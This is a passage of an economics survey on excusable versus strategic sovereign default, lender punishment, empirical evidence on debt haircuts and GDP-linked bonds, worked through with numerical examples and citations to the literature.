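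If negotiations always succeeded, no government would pay more than 10, because it could default and settle for that. Lenders would not advance 13. If negotiations fail half the time, a defaulting government expects to keep only 5 of the 20, so it will pay up to 15 when it can. Lenders now break even, since 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 13. The expected waste is

probability of bad luck × probability that negotiations fail × output lost = 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2

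All of this waste follows honest defaults, because the threat deters dishonest ones. If creditors could tell the two apart, they would always settle after an honest default, and there would be no waste.

Dooley, in *Can Output Losses Following International Financial Crises be Avoided?*, suggests that borrowers and lenders deliberately make international debt hard to renegotiate because lenders cannot tell whether hardship is real. A long recession in the debtor country doesn't benefit its creditors after either kind of default, so they have to commit to this punishment in advance. If they could call it off after bad luck, they would also be tempted to call it off after a strategic default.

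### An auditor who makes mistakes

Between a perfect audit and no information lies the more likely case of an auditor who is usually right. Suppose that an auditor examines every plea, exposes 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. The government pays 5 whenever it pleads. Lenders ignore pleas that the auditor accepts, and end trust with probability q after a rejection. The truth condition becomes

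0.8 × q × 0.97 × V ≥ 20, so q × 0.97 × V = 25

Each rejection now has to cost the government 25 instead of 20, because a fifth of lies get through. But an honest government suffers a rejection in only 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of periods:

V = 5 + 0.97 × V − 0.02 × 25, so V = 4.5 ÷ 0.03 = 150

The required probability is q = 25 ÷ (0.97 × 150), or about 17%. Lenders could get the same effect by suspending loans for a little over six periods after each rejection. Although the auditor is wrong fairly often, using one recovers 117 of the 133 lost to hidden information. The government would still gain from the arrangement if it paid the auditor a flat fee of up to 3.5 a period.

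The recovery is so large because the cost to an honest government depends on the ratio of the two error figures:

cost per period = 4 × (share of true pleas rejected ÷ share of false pleas exposed)

With no auditor, lenders treat true and false pleas alike, so the ratio is 1 and the cost is 4. The auditor lowers the ratio to one-eighth. An auditor who rejected 80% of all pleas to please the creditors would return the ratio to 1 and the value of trust to 33. An auditor under the government's influence who exposed only 20% of false pleas would also be useless, because the government would still gain from lying even if lenders ended trust after every rejection. The auditor has to be independent of both sides but can make many mistakes.

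Lenders can also accept no excuses and require a flat payment of 21 in every state. This requires no plea and no auditor, and a risk-neutral government would choose it. A risk-averse government's choice depends on whether anyone can verify the hardship. The table assumes the logarithmic preferences used earlier and a government that can neither save nor insure itself once it loses its lenders. The last column shows the average gain in satisfaction per period compared with having no loans.

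| Arrangement | Value of trust, risk-neutral government | Gain per period, risk-averse government |
|---|---|---|
| Relief, visible states | 167 | 0.163 |
| Relief, hidden states, every plea punished | 33 | 0.084 |
| Relief, hidden states, imperfect auditor | 150 | 0.153 |
| Flat payment, no excuses | 167 | 0.139 |

With these numbers, full relief is worse for the government than no relief if nobody can check whether the hardship is real, and relief with an imperfect auditor is better than either. A more risk-averse government might accept even unchecked relief.

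In *Crisis costs and debtor discipline*, Gai, Hayes and Shin (2001) model an official body that receives an imperfect signal of whether a default was strategic and eases the crisis if the default appears to be due to bad luck. A better signal makes the debtor more willing to pay and leads creditors to lend more. But easing the crisis also makes the debtor less afraid to default, and beyond some point this outweighs the benefit of the signal. Overall lending is lower than it would be if creditors relied only on the threat of a harsh crisis, although the debtor can still be better off. More generous relief therefore requires a more accurate signal of why the debtor defaulted.

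### Default as part of the bargain

Assuming that a lender ends trust at random simplifies the algebra. Dovis derives a more realistic punishment by asking which arrangement would best serve a government and its lenders when the government can't commit to repay and lenders can't see how its economy is doing.

In the model, lenders supply imported inputs, which the country uses to make goods for itself and for export, and it repays the debt with the exports. Only the government observes how productive the home sector is. When it reports a bad shock, it repays less now, but lenders reduce what it can expect to consume later. A government whose shock is real accepts these terms because it needs the money now, while one that is doing well gains less from immediate relief and prefers to keep its later consumption.

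After a long enough run of bad shocks, the country's prospects under the arrangement are little better than they would be without foreign credit or trade. It has little to lose by keeping whatever inputs lenders send, so they send few. Output falls, and so does the country's ability to repay. Both sides would gain by resetting the terms if they could do it only once. But a government that expected a reset would have had no reason to report honestly in the earlier years. When productivity recovers, the country runs a large trade surplus, repays part of the debt and regains access to credit.

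This cycle arises only when lenders cannot see the shocks and the government cannot commit to repay. If lenders could see the shocks, the arrangement would never reach a point where both sides could do better. If the government could commit, lenders could keep supplying inputs in full, and a run of bad reports would only shift income from the country to its lenders.

Dovis also shows that ordinary bonds with fixed payments can produce this outcome. A bad shock makes default more likely, which lowers the market price of the government's long-term debt. That gives the government some relief at its lenders' expense without a missed payment. An outright default comes only after a run of bad shocks, and Dovis calls it excusable. On this account, a painful default can be part of a good arrangement, and outsiders who make restructurings quicker and easier may leave countries worse off in the long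 run.

That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Lenders in the model know nothing about the home economy, though Dovis expects the main results to hold if lenders receive noisy signals. The auditor example suggests that even noisy signals could remove most of the waste. The model also assumes that lenders can stop a defaulter from saving abroad, which Grossman and Han considered unrealistic. And the punishment works only if creditors can't agree to end it early.

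### Hardship that is real but self-inflicted

So far the government has known something about its circumstances that lenders do not. In other cases everyone can see that times are bad, but lenders cannot see whether the government took proper care to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. The government's claim of hardship is true, so an auditor who checks only whether times are bad will confirm it.

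Suppose lenders in the loan example can verify the state perfectly. The government can hold the probability of a bad state at 0.2 by spending 2 a period on precautions, such as flood defenses or bank supervision, and the probability is 0.4 if it spends nothing. Full relief leaves it 41 to spend in either state before it pays for precautions, so it gains nothing from them and doesn't take them. The lenders' average receipts fall from 21 to 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17, and they lose money.

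Precautions make a good state 20 percentage points more likely. They are worth the 2 they cost only if the government is at least 10 better off in a good state than in a bad one. Lenders can create this gap by charging 23 in a good state and 13 in a bad one, which still averages 21. Relief therefore falls from 20 to 10, and the government bears half of a misfortune that lenders know is genuine. Verifying the state more accurately would not change this, but verifying the precautions would help.

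Atkeson (1991), in *International Lending with Moral Hazard and Risk of Repudiation*, studies a harder case in which lenders can't see whether a country invests or consumes its loans, and the country may also refuse to repay. Under the best contract, money flows out of the country after the lowest output, when insurance would send money in. Lenders have to make that outcome unattractive because it is more likely if the country consumed the loan.

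The risk of repudiation limits how harshly lenders can punish a poor result, as well as how much they can lend. In *North-South Lending with Moral Hazard and Repudiation Risk*, a country would have the strongest incentive to invest well if it had to hand lenders everything available after a poor result. But it would default if faced with that demand, so lenders have to settle for less. The country then has less reason to invest well, and lending, investment and output all fall.

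In Atkeson's setting, lenders may deny new loans to a government in a slump even if they fully believe its excuse. They can also be confident that it invested as it should have, because the contract gave it reason to, but they must still restrict credit to give the next government the same reason. Dovis reports that the main results about default also hold when the hidden element is costly effort of this kind.

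### Judging the government instead of the plea

Lenders may not need to agree on any punishment if they are unsure what kind of government they are dealing with. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a government is honest and pleads hardship only in bad states, and a 10% chance that it is an opportunist that pleads every time. An honest government pleads with probability 0.2, so after one plea the chance that this one is honest falls to

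(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 64%

Lenders' estimate of the probability that the government is honest falls to 26% after a second plea in a row and 7% after a third. They raise their interest rate or stop lending because they trust the government less, so no one has to enforce a penalty that hurts both sides. But an honest government has a 1 in 125 chance of three bad periods in a row, and lenders would then probably mistake it for a dishonest one.

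A real opportunist would sometimes pay to look honest, so lenders learn less from each payment. Earlier models of government type mostly treated the default decision as the only signal. *Sound and Fury* (2021) lets lenders learn from everything the government does, including its borrowing, and adds temporary cash shortages that lenders can't observe. Lenders may then mistake a sound government that is short of cash for a bad one.

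*Sovereign Default and Government Reputation* (Fourakis, 2025) finds evidence that investors learn from ordinary policy. It uses prices of insurance against default and International Monetary Fund forecasts to show that an unexpectedly large budget deficit raises the perceived risk of future default by more than the extra debt can explain. Inflation surprises also change the perceived risk. These results are consistent with investors revising their opinion of the policymakers, although the regressions can't measure that opinion directly.

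Fourakis then builds a model with responsible and irresponsible governments and fits it to data on interest rates after past restructurings. In the model, most governments that default have already ruined their reputations by borrowing rapidly, so lenders learn little from the default itself and have made up their minds before they hear a plea of hardship. In normal times, about 98% of the countries paying high interest rates in the model have irresponsible governments. Irresponsible governments that receive debt relief borrow their way back into crisis within two or three years.

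The exception is a large shock that everyone can see, such as the Covid pandemic. Responsible governments then have to borrow heavily too, so heavy borrowing is a weaker sign of irresponsibility. Relief given at such a time can help for up to a decade.

The model also gives a reason for caution about transparency. A responsible government borrows about a quarter less when lenders can't observe its type, because it wants to prove itself, and it defaults less than a fifth as often. If lenders could see its type, this motive would vanish and governments would borrow too much. Fourakis puts the loss at 0.85% of permanent consumption for a representative consumer. Rules that cap borrowing can also backfire, because they make irresponsible governments look more careful, so responsible ones must borrow even less to stand out. The auditor in the loan example checks the state of the world but not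 the government's type, so the government could still have reason to prove itself by borrowing less.

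## Do lenders in practice treat the two kinds of default differently?

Lenders tend to accept larger losses from governments that have suffered worse shocks, as the theory of excusable default predicts. There is much less evidence that they punish governments they think could have paid. No dataset records a government's true reason for defaulting, so researchers infer it from the state of the economy, how the government negotiated or the help it received from aid donors.

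### Do defaults come in bad times?

Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in “Bad Times”?*, compared economic output with defaults on private foreign loans from 1820 to 2004 and found a surprisingly weak link. The theory can explain why many countries kept paying through slumps, since Adam and Grill calculated that an ordinary recession rarely justifies default, but the many defaults in good times are harder for it to explain.

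Part of this puzzle may come from how economists measure bad times. Suppose output falls from 100 to 90 and stays there. A smooth trend line drawn through the whole series bends down to meet the lower level, so a default at 90 can look like a default in normal times. In *Do Countries Default in Bad Times?*, Panizza repeats the exercise with a newer method of separating trend from cycle and gets results closer to what the models predict.

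Even a strong link between default and bad times would not show that lenders excuse these defaults. Standard models of strategic default also predict default in deep recessions, because the main cost of default in those models is lost output, and a government has less output to lose in a slump. Eberhardt (2021) points out in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* that in the original reputation model of Eaton and Gersovitz, a government defaults only in good times, because it needs to keep borrowing in bad ones. The timing of defaults is evidence against that model, but it can't distinguish an excused default from a strategic one in a slump.

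### Settling before a default or after it

How a government treats its creditors might reveal more. Asonuma and Trebesch (2015), in *Sovereign Debt Restructurings*, classified 179 restructurings with private foreign creditors between 1978 and 2010. In 68 of them, or 38%, the government reached a deal without first defaulting unilaterally. They call these restructurings preemptive, including some in which the government briefly missed payments after talks had begun. Belize, for example, opened negotiations in August 2006, stopped paying interest in December with the creditor committee's agreement, and completed its exchange in January.

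Creditors lost 18% on average in preemptive deals and 48% in the other 111. Preemptive deals took about one year, compared with five for the others. Countries that made preemptive deals also returned to credit markets sooner and avoided the long fall in output that followed unilateral defaults.

Asonuma and Trebesch do not claim to show cause and effect, so their findings do not establish that lenders reward governments for dealing with them honestly. Their model suggests a different explanation, in which a government that sees trouble coming negotiates early, while one that defaults outright has usually just suffered an unexpected fall in income. The data fit this account, since rising debt, falling credit ratings and weak growth help to predict preemptive deals but not unilateral defaults. The governments that wait longest for new loans may therefore be the ones with the more sudden misfortune,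 contrary to what a theory of excuses would predict.

Bargaining can also explain the smaller haircuts. Before a default, creditors can reject an offer and hope for full payment, so the government has to offer them better terms than it would after a default, when their claim pays nothing until they settle. The gap in duration may partly reflect how cases are classified. If early talks fail and the government then stops paying without its creditors' consent, the case counts as a unilateral default, so the negotiations left in the preemptive group are the ones that went well.

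Other researchers have tried to measure governments' conduct directly. Enderlein, Trebesch and von Daniels built an index of how coercively governments treat their creditors during debt crises, and Trebesch and Zabel studied the output costs of hard and soft defaults. Müller and Uhrig-Homburg (2015), in *Drivers of Sovereign Recovery Risk*, cite earlier work by Trebesch in which aggressive government debt policies were associated with less outside finance for the country's companies.

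Comparisons of this kind can mislead because harsh conduct and deep crises tend to occur together. Suppose output falls by 10% in a deep crisis and 2% in a mild one, however the government behaves. If 80% of harsh defaults and 20% of gentle ones happen in deep crises, output will fall by an average of 8.4% after harsh defaults and 3.6% after gentle ones. Harsh conduct would appear to reduce output by 4.8 percentage points even though it had no effect. Researchers can control for the depth of a crisis, but only as well as they can measure it. A desperate government may also treat its creditors harshly, so harsh conduct does not prove that it could have paid.

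### Does more hardship earn more relief?

Edwards (2015), in *Sovereign Default, Debt Restructuring, and Recovery Rates*, tests Grossman and Van Huyck's theory on 180 restructurings from 1978 to 2010. If lenders excuse defaults according to how bad the times are, worse shocks should lead to larger haircuts. Edwards counts how many of four shocks each country suffered in the six years before its restructuring:

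- a war, civil conflict, coup or attempted coup
- a fall in GDP of at least 8%
- a fall of at least 15% in the price of the country's exports relative to its imports
- a currency crisis with a devaluation of at least 20%

In the main regressions, each shock adds between 4 and 7 percentage points to the haircut, and the result holds under many changes of method. Being among the world's poorest countries adds far more, between 23 and 42 points. Of the four shocks, war and civil conflict have the largest effect. A currency crisis has no significant effect of its own, perhaps because devaluations are so common in developing countries that creditors don't accept them as an excuse.

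Many of the shocks Edwards counts in the six-year window may have come after the default, because an average of 6.2 years passed between default and restructuring in the cases with data. Argentina defaulted on December 23, 2001, and devalued the peso two weeks later. The devaluation counts toward Argentina's excuse, although it can't have been a reason for missing payments in December. A shock that follows a default may still reduce what a country can pay, and so justify a larger haircut, but it doesn't show that the default itself was excusable.

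Wars and coups are also ambiguous, since they can change a government's willingness to pay as well as its means. Meyer presents a list of the largest creditor losses since 1815 that includes Spain's default of 1823. Foreign intervention restored the absolute monarchy that year, and Ferdinand VII repudiated the previous liberal government's debts, leaving creditors with nothing. A regression that counts foreign intervention as hardship would treat this as a well-excused default, although it looks more like a political decision not to pay.

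### Was Argentina's haircut excessive?

Edwards then compares the haircuts the regressions predict with those creditors actually took. For Argentina, the predicted haircut is the average from 20 regressions, and the actual haircut accounts for the small value its GDP warrants had at the time.

| Restructuring | Predicted haircut | Actual haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1984–1990 | 26.9% | 27.3% |
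| Argentina, 2005 | 47.1% | 74.8% |
| Greece, 2012 | 62.9% | 64% |

Edwards concludes that Argentina's haircut was excessive. Argentina stands out in 21 of 26 statistical tests for unusual cases. It had suffered two of the four shocks and was not a poor country. Of the 25 restructurings with deeper haircuts than Argentina's, 18 were in very poor African countries and four in some of the poorest countries in Latin America.

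Argentina's government argued that the terms of its 2005 debt exchange were fair, given the shocks and the hardship its people had suffered. Many creditors disagreed, and only 76.2% accepted, compared with 96% in 17 exchanges between 1999 and 2010. Argentina reopened the offer in 2010, but holders of about 7% of the original debt still refused. Two investment funds sued in the United States, arguing that the haircut was unusually high and that Argentina could afford to pay more. They won a ruling that Argentina had to pay them whenever it paid the holders of its new bonds. The two sides reached no agreement, and in August 2014 an industry body declared Argentina in default again.

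The funds may not have cared whether the excuse was good, so their decision to sue may not be evidence that lenders rejected it. They specialized in distressed debt and had been buying the defaulted bonds in the secondary market, so they had a reason to sue as long as they expected to win more than they had paid.

Neighboring Uruguay is a useful comparison because it had a similar currency crisis and fall in GDP at about the same time, and its export prices fell further relative to its import prices. Its 2003 exchange took 63 days, against almost 1,300 for Argentina's, and 93% of bondholders accepted. But Uruguay's creditors lost much less than Argentina's, only 9.8%, and kept the full face value of their bonds. They may have cooperated because the terms were better rather than because they thought Uruguay was honest.

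The outlier tests also allow a wide range of haircuts. Uruguay's shocks were at least as bad as Argentina's and its haircut was about 65 percentage points smaller, yet Uruguay's haircut passes the tests, while Argentina's fails. Hardship, at least as Edwards measures it, leaves most of the difference between the two haircuts unexplained.

The close match for Greece is weaker evidence than it seems. Greece had only one of the four shocks, a collapse in output. In one of the regressions behind the forecast, that shock adds about 5 percentage points to the predicted haircut, while Greece's debt ratio of 96.6% of GDP adds about 32. Creditors may have accepted a large loss because the debt was so large, whether or not they thought the default was excusable. The nine separate forecasts also range from 52% to 81%. Edwards discloses that part of the paper, including the history of the Argentine default,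 draws on a report for the law firm White & Case.

### Sorting defaults by access to cheap loans

Müller and Uhrig-Homburg label each default as excusable or strategic based on how much of the country's foreign debt is concessional, meaning lent on easier terms than the market would offer. They reason that aid donors and other official lenders will help a country in genuine distress, so a country with a good excuse should have more of this debt. They prefer this measure because a government can't easily manipulate it. They split 102 restructurings at the median, labeling a default excusable if concessional loans made up more than 21% of the country's foreign debt in the year before the restructuring, and strategic otherwise.

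They expected the threat of punishment to reduce haircuts only in the strategic half, because a country with no money can pay little however severe the threat. They measured that threat indirectly, using creditors' legal rights and economic growth. Strong rights suggest a developed financial system, which a default would damage. Slow growth suggests that the country needs new foreign loans soon and would suffer more if it lost access to them.

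The results appear to fit this prediction. Both measures are statistically significant only in the strategic half. A one-standard-deviation increase in creditor rights lowers the predicted haircut by 14 points in the strategic half and raises it by 1 point in the excusable half.

However, a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. The estimated effect of growth is nearly the same in both halves (2.3 and 2.0) but less precise among the excusable defaults. The estimates for creditor rights are further apart, at −0.141 and 0.030. If the two halves are treated as independent samples, the difference of 0.171 has a standard error of about 0.099, so it is 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of about two.

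The labels are also uncertain. Splitting a sample at its midpoint labels half the defaults strategic, whatever the true share. Concessional lending goes mainly to poor countries, so the split may reflect a borrower's income more than whether its default was excusable. And since defaults often last for years, a country may take on concessional loans because it defaulted and lost other sources of credit. In the excusable group, the concessional share rose by about 6 percentage points over the six years up to the year before restructuring.

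The median predicted haircut is 51% for the defaults labeled excusable and 28% for those labeled strategic. Lenders therefore recover more from the governments that supposedly chose not to pay. This makes sense if those governments have more money and more to lose from a long dispute. But it makes the size of a haircut an unreliable sign of bad faith. Edwards sees an unusually large haircut as a sign that a government took too much, while Müller and Uhrig-Homburg expect large haircuts where the government had a better excuse.

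### Who gets new loans afterward?

If lenders excuse some defaults and punish others, the difference should show in their later lending. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) follows 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign lenders to 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. Half of all defaulters borrowed again from at least one private lender within nine months. The paper doesn't sort defaults into excusable and strategic, but some of the countries that waited many years had defaulted during war or political collapse, such as Vietnam in 1982 and Albania in 1991, and others were among the world's poorest. Creditors had typically taken very large losses in these cases, including 90% in Mauritania.

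These countries were among the last to get new loans, though they should have been among the first if lenders had decided by the quality of the excuse. Lenders may have fully accepted that Albania could not pay and still doubted that it would soon be able to. They can refuse to lend because they expect not to be repaid as easily as to punish a default, and records of lending alone don't show which reason they had.

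Eberhardt describes research by Gelos and coauthors that fits the theory better. They find little sign that repeated defaults harm a country's access to credit, provided it settles with its creditors fairly quickly. Edwards argues that talks should be short when both sides agree on how bad the shocks were and long when they disagree. If so, the finding suggests that lenders soon forgive a default whose excuse they accept. But a country can also settle quickly because it has money to offer, and lenders would be willing to lend to such a country anyway.

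Lenders seem to remember defaults. Eberhardt cites Catão and Mano's estimate that, in the first years after returning to the market, countries with a history of default pay an extra 2.5 percentage points of interest in historical data and 3.5 points in modern data. In Eberhardt's study of up to 114 developing countries from 1970 to 2015, measures of reputation and of crises in connected countries predict default better than measures of direct punishment or domestic politics. These results support the view that a record of default matters to lenders, but they don't show that lenders penalize excusable defaults less.

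The most direct evidence that lenders treat the two kinds of default differently comes from history. In a 2007 book, Tomz argues that creditors have been much more lenient toward borrowers whose default was clearly unavoidable than toward those that seemed too quick to default. Tomz sorts borrowers into "stalwarts" that pay even in bad times, "fair-weather" borrowers that pay only in good times, and "lemons" that sometimes default even in good times. Tomz also searched tens of thousands of press clippings that British bondholders collected between 1870 and 1914 and found almost no mention of sanctions, which suggests that lenders relied on reputation rather than force. Mitchener and Weidenmier dispute this last point, estimating that a defaulter of that era had a one-in-three chance of facing extreme sanctions, such as military pressure or foreign control of its finances.

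### Which assumption better explains what governments owe?

Economists have also tested the two ideas by building a model of each and comparing the results with real debts. Daniel and Nam (2021), in *The Greek Debt Crisis*, do this for Greece, which owed about 105% of GDP in the years before its crisis. In their strategic model, a government defaults whenever that leaves it better off, and a default wipes out the whole debt but costs output and access to credit. In their excusable model, it always pays as much as it can:

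payment = the smaller of the debt and the government's ability to pay

The government's ability to pay rises with output, and lenders impose no penalty if it pays up to that limit.

The strategic model can reproduce Greece's high debt if default is costly enough, but not its crisis. As output falls, default becomes more tempting and lenders demand much higher interest. The government then borrows less, so its debt falls and it escapes the crisis, whereas Greece's actual debt rose sharply as its output fell. In the excusable model, interest rates rise more slowly because lenders expect partial payment even after a default. Once debt nears the limit, the government has a reason to borrow still more, because it won't have to repay the additional debt if it defaults. This produces the rise in debt before the crisis, and it means a reliable excuse encourages risky borrowing.

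Daniel and Nam estimate Greece's ability to pay from the Greek crisis itself, so the fit is not an independent test of the theory. They also assume that the government never defaults strategically and that lenders never punish an excusable default, so the model can't show whether either is true.

*Optimal Sovereign Debt under Excusable Default* (Collard, Habib and Rochet, 2015) finds a much larger gap between the two assumptions. A government that defaults only when it runs out of money would choose a debt of about 85% of GDP, compared with 2.7% for one that defaults whenever defaulting would leave it better off. Lenders charge the first government less interest because they expect it to do everything it can to pay, so it can afford to borrow more.

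Their limit on borrowing extends Buiter and Rahbari's formula for the largest sustainable debt to a world in which growth is uncertain:

maximum borrowing = s × k ÷ (1 + r − k)

where s is the largest primary surplus the government can run, as a share of GDP, and r is the safe interest rate. The last term, k, depends on how fast output must grow for the government to avoid default. It equals one plus that growth rate, multiplied by the probability that growth will be at least that high, and the maximum comes from choosing the growth rate that makes k as large as possible. If growth is certain, k is simply one plus the growth rate, and the result is the same as in the earlier formula.

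Suppose the largest surplus is 5% of GDP, the interest rate is 3% and growth is always 2%. The limit is then 510% of GDP. If growth instead varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, k falls to about 0.964 and the limit falls to about 73%. The drop is steep because the model assumes lenders recover nothing after a default, and because a lower limit on future borrowing also reduces what the government can repay today.

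The models behind the 85% and 2.7% figures differ in more than the type of default. In the excusable model, the government cares only about its own spending while it is in office, and its debt includes what it owes to its own citizens as well as to foreigners. In the strategic model, the government cares about the whole population forever, and only foreign debt counts. Collard and colleagues can raise the strategic figure to 85%, but only by assuming that default costs 49.5% of GDP or that a defaulter has just a 2.3% chance each year of regaining access to credit. Both assumptions are implausible, so a simple model of strategic default has trouble explaining large debts. But these results don't show how much of the gap between 85% and 2.7% comes from whether default is excusable.

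"Excusable" also has an unusual meaning in this model. Grossman and Van Huyck's theory requires excusable defaults to go unpunished, but here the leaders lose power permanently if the government defaults, which is why it tries so hard to pay. The 85% figure depends on this severe political penalty, and lenders' forgiveness plays no part in it. There is some evidence that default has a political penalty. Eberhardt cites a study of 19 defaults between 1980 and 2003 in which the ruling parties lost votes in all but one of the elections that followed. The baseline model also implies only about one default every six centuries. Adding occasional economic disasters raises the yearly chance of default from 0.167% to 0.971% and lowers the debt the government chooses to 70% of GDP.

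A third kind of model can reach similar debt levels even though lenders in it don't excuse defaults. *The Self-Fulfilling Default Model* (Okachi, 2026) studies crises in which lenders refuse to renew a government's loans because they expect it to default, and their refusal then makes it default. An extended version of the model, with partial repayment and long crises, produces an average debt of 118.0% of GDP, close to Greece's actual average of 117.1%. It is less accurate just before default, when it produces 121.6% and the actual figure was 160%. Since a model without excusable default can match Greece's average debt this closely, high debt isn't strong evidence that lenders excuse defaults.

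### Forgiveness or bargaining power?

Edwards's finding that haircuts rise with hardship is equally consistent with the idea that lenders agreed in advance to excuse default in bad times and with Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining view. If a government owes 100 but can pay only 60 after a disaster, lenders will accept 60 under either view.

The two explanations make different predictions about a government that could have paid 90 but settled for 60. If reputation supports lending, lenders who know it held back 30 should charge it more or lend it less from then on. If only bargaining power matters, its next loan should depend on what lenders expect they can collect in the future, not on what it held back.

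A better test would compare governments that imposed similar haircuts and had similar prospects afterward, but differed in how much they could have paid. Researchers could estimate that amount from information available before the default, so that neither the default's consequences nor the final settlement affected which defaults counted as excusable. Loan-level records like those of Graf von Luckner and Horn could then show whether the same lenders resumed lending sooner to the governments that had been less able to pay. The test would still miss some of what lenders knew at the time, and there may be too few comparable defaults for a firm answer.

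## Can the excuse be written into the bond?

An ordinary bond promises the same amount whatever happens, so when a government pays less, lenders have to guess why. A bond can instead specify what the government owes in each state of the world. In the loan example, it would promise 25 in a good state and 5 in a bad one. A government that paid 5 in a bad state would be keeping its promise, so lenders would have no default to excuse.

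A written formula avoids the waste that comes with default, but it doesn't make a government pay in good years. Repayment still depends on the government having its own reasons to pay.

### Four kinds of formula

Three of the main designs are called linkers, floaters and extendibles, names that come from *State-Contingent Debt Instruments for Sovereigns* (2017), a staff study by the International Monetary Fund. Linkers and floaters are both GDP-linked bonds.

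A linker adjusts the principal:

principal owed = original principal × (GDP now ÷ GDP at issue)

Interest is a fixed percentage of the adjusted principal, so it falls in a slump too. VoxEU's *Benefits of GDP-indexed bonds for issuing countries, investors and international financial stability* favors this design, with GDP measured in current prices to protect holders against inflation as well.

A floater leaves the principal alone and adjusts the interest rate:

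interest rate = GDP growth rate + fixed margin

BSI Economics' *Growth-indexed bonds* sets the margin so that the expected return equals that of an ordinary bond. If ordinary bonds pay 4% and investors expect growth of 2%, the margin is 2%.

A GDP warrant pays only when output passes a threshold:

payment = share × (actual GDP − baseline GDP) if actual GDP is above the baseline, otherwise nothing

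The warrants Argentina issued in 2005 had two further conditions, according to *Uncertainty Premia, Sovereign Default Risk, and State-Contingent Debt* (Roch and Roldán, 2022). Growth in the reference year had to exceed a baseline rate, which started at 4.3% and fell gradually to 3%, and payments would stop once they totaled 48 cents per unit.

An extendible bond changes the repayment date:

repayment date = original date, or a later date if the trigger occurs

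A clause in Grenada's 2015 bond works in a similar way, postponing payments after a hurricane of a given strength.

To compare these designs, suppose a government's debt and its country's GDP are both 100, and GDP then falls 5% to 95. Prices are stable, and the government neither borrows more nor repays anything that year. The linker pays 2% interest because investors expected growth to add another 2% to the principal. The floater's interest rate can't go below zero.

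| Type of debt | Principal owed | Debt as a share of GDP | Interest for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bond, 4% | 100 | 105.3% | 4 |
| Linker, 2% | 95 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Floater, growth plus 2% | 100 | 105.3% | 0 |
| Extendible bond, 4% | 100 | 105.3% | 4 |

Only the linker keeps the debt ratio at 100%. If a quarter of the debt were linkers and the rest ordinary bonds, the ratio would rise to about 103.9%. The floater saves more cash during the slump. Money and Banking's *GDP-Linked Bonds* points out that the government can then either let the debt ratio rise and spend the saved interest on fighting the recession, or use any primary surplus to buy back bonds. The extendible bond doesn't reduce the debt, but if 20 of the 100 fell due during the slump, the government wouldn't have to find new lenders for that 20 at such a bad time.

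Warrants are not in the table because they give a government no relief in a slump beyond the haircut creditors have already accepted. They give creditors a share of any strong recovery, and are usually added to make a restructuring more attractive to them. Warrants can therefore settle an argument over whether the government is understating what it can repay, since creditors get more if its forecasts prove too gloomy.

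### The case for GDP-linked bonds

The economist Robert Shiller's 1993 book *Macro Markets* proposed markets in claims on national income, which would let societies spread their largest economic risks. Kamstra and Shiller later argued that such claims would give people and their pension funds "a stake in the wealth of the nation." A pensioner who held bonds linked to GDP in current prices would have some protection against inflation and would share in the country's growth much as the average earner does.

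Growth-linked bonds appeal to governments mainly because payments fall when growth is slow. Fixed interest payments can force a government to raise taxes or cut spending then, which may deepen the slump, as the US Council of Economic Advisers explains in *Growth-Indexed Bonds*. Growth-linked payments reduce the need to cut social spending in a slump and could restrain overspending in a boom, according to the United Nations' *GDP Indexed Bonds* (2005).

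The effect on debt follows from a standard equation. Leaving aside exchange rates and one-off costs,

change in debt ratio = (r − g) × d + primary deficit

where r is the real interest rate, g is real growth and d is the debt ratio. If the government pays g plus a margin on all its debt, the first term becomes the margin times d, and growth drops out. Without indexing, a surprise of 3 percentage points in growth moves the ratio by about 3 points when debt is 100% of GDP, but by less than 1 point when debt is 30%, so heavily indebted governments gain the most. Indexing can't offset the whole effect of a slump, because tax revenue falls too and the primary deficit grows.

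In *Reviving the Case for GDP-Indexed Bonds*, Borensztein and Mauro simulate these effects and find that indexing could make runaway debt much less likely. They also expect investors to charge little for the insurance, because growth rates in different countries don't move closely together. For example, an investor might hold bonds from 20 countries, each with a return that typically varies by 3 percentage points. If the returns are unrelated, the portfolio's return varies by only about 0.7 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between countries, it varies by about 1.7 points, so a worldwide recession would still hurt the investor.

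The IMF estimated how much more a government could safely owe if some of its debt were linkers. Its estimates of the debt limit, as a percentage of GDP, are:

| What the debt consists of | Advanced economies | Emerging markets | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing mix | 137 | 58 | 40 |
| Local currency only, no linkers | 137 | 98 | 54 |
| Local currency only, one-fifth linkers | 152 | 106 | 54 |
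| Local currency only, half linkers | 175 | 120 | 52 |

Emerging markets would gain 40 points by borrowing in their own currency and only 8 more by linking a fifth of that debt to GDP. Low-income countries would gain nothing from GDP-linked bonds, because the extra interest would outweigh the protection. The calculations cautiously assume that investors charge about 2 percentage points for the risk of varying payments, but they leave out any charge for the bonds' novelty or for the difficulty of reselling them.

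In Roch and Roldán's model, fitted to Argentina before 2001, the best bond design they consider cuts the annual chance of default from 6% to 2.5% if lenders trust their own forecasts. The benefit to the country is equivalent to a permanent 1.6% rise in consumption.

### Why are these bonds so rare?

Despite these estimates, Roch and Roldán cite a count of only 38 issues of state-contingent government debt of any kind, starting with the American Confederacy's cotton bonds in 1863. Governments issued most of the recent ones during restructurings. Most governments the IMF surveyed were content with the kinds of debt they already had.

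One reason is cost, because investors demand a premium, or extra return, for holding a GDP-linked bond instead of an ordinary one. Estimates of this premium based only on how GDP moves with stock or bond markets are mostly low. The IMF lists figures of 17 to 36 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for broad groups of countries, but Kamstra and Shiller put the premium for the United States at 150.

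Even a modest premium can cancel the benefit. A government that owes 100% of GDP and pays an extra percentage point of interest on all of it adds about 10% of GDP to its debt over a decade, twice what full indexing saves in a 5% slump. Blanchard, Mauro and Acalin discuss this trade-off in *The case for growth-indexed bonds in advanced economies today* (VoxEU) but still favor large issues by advanced economies, especially in the euro area.

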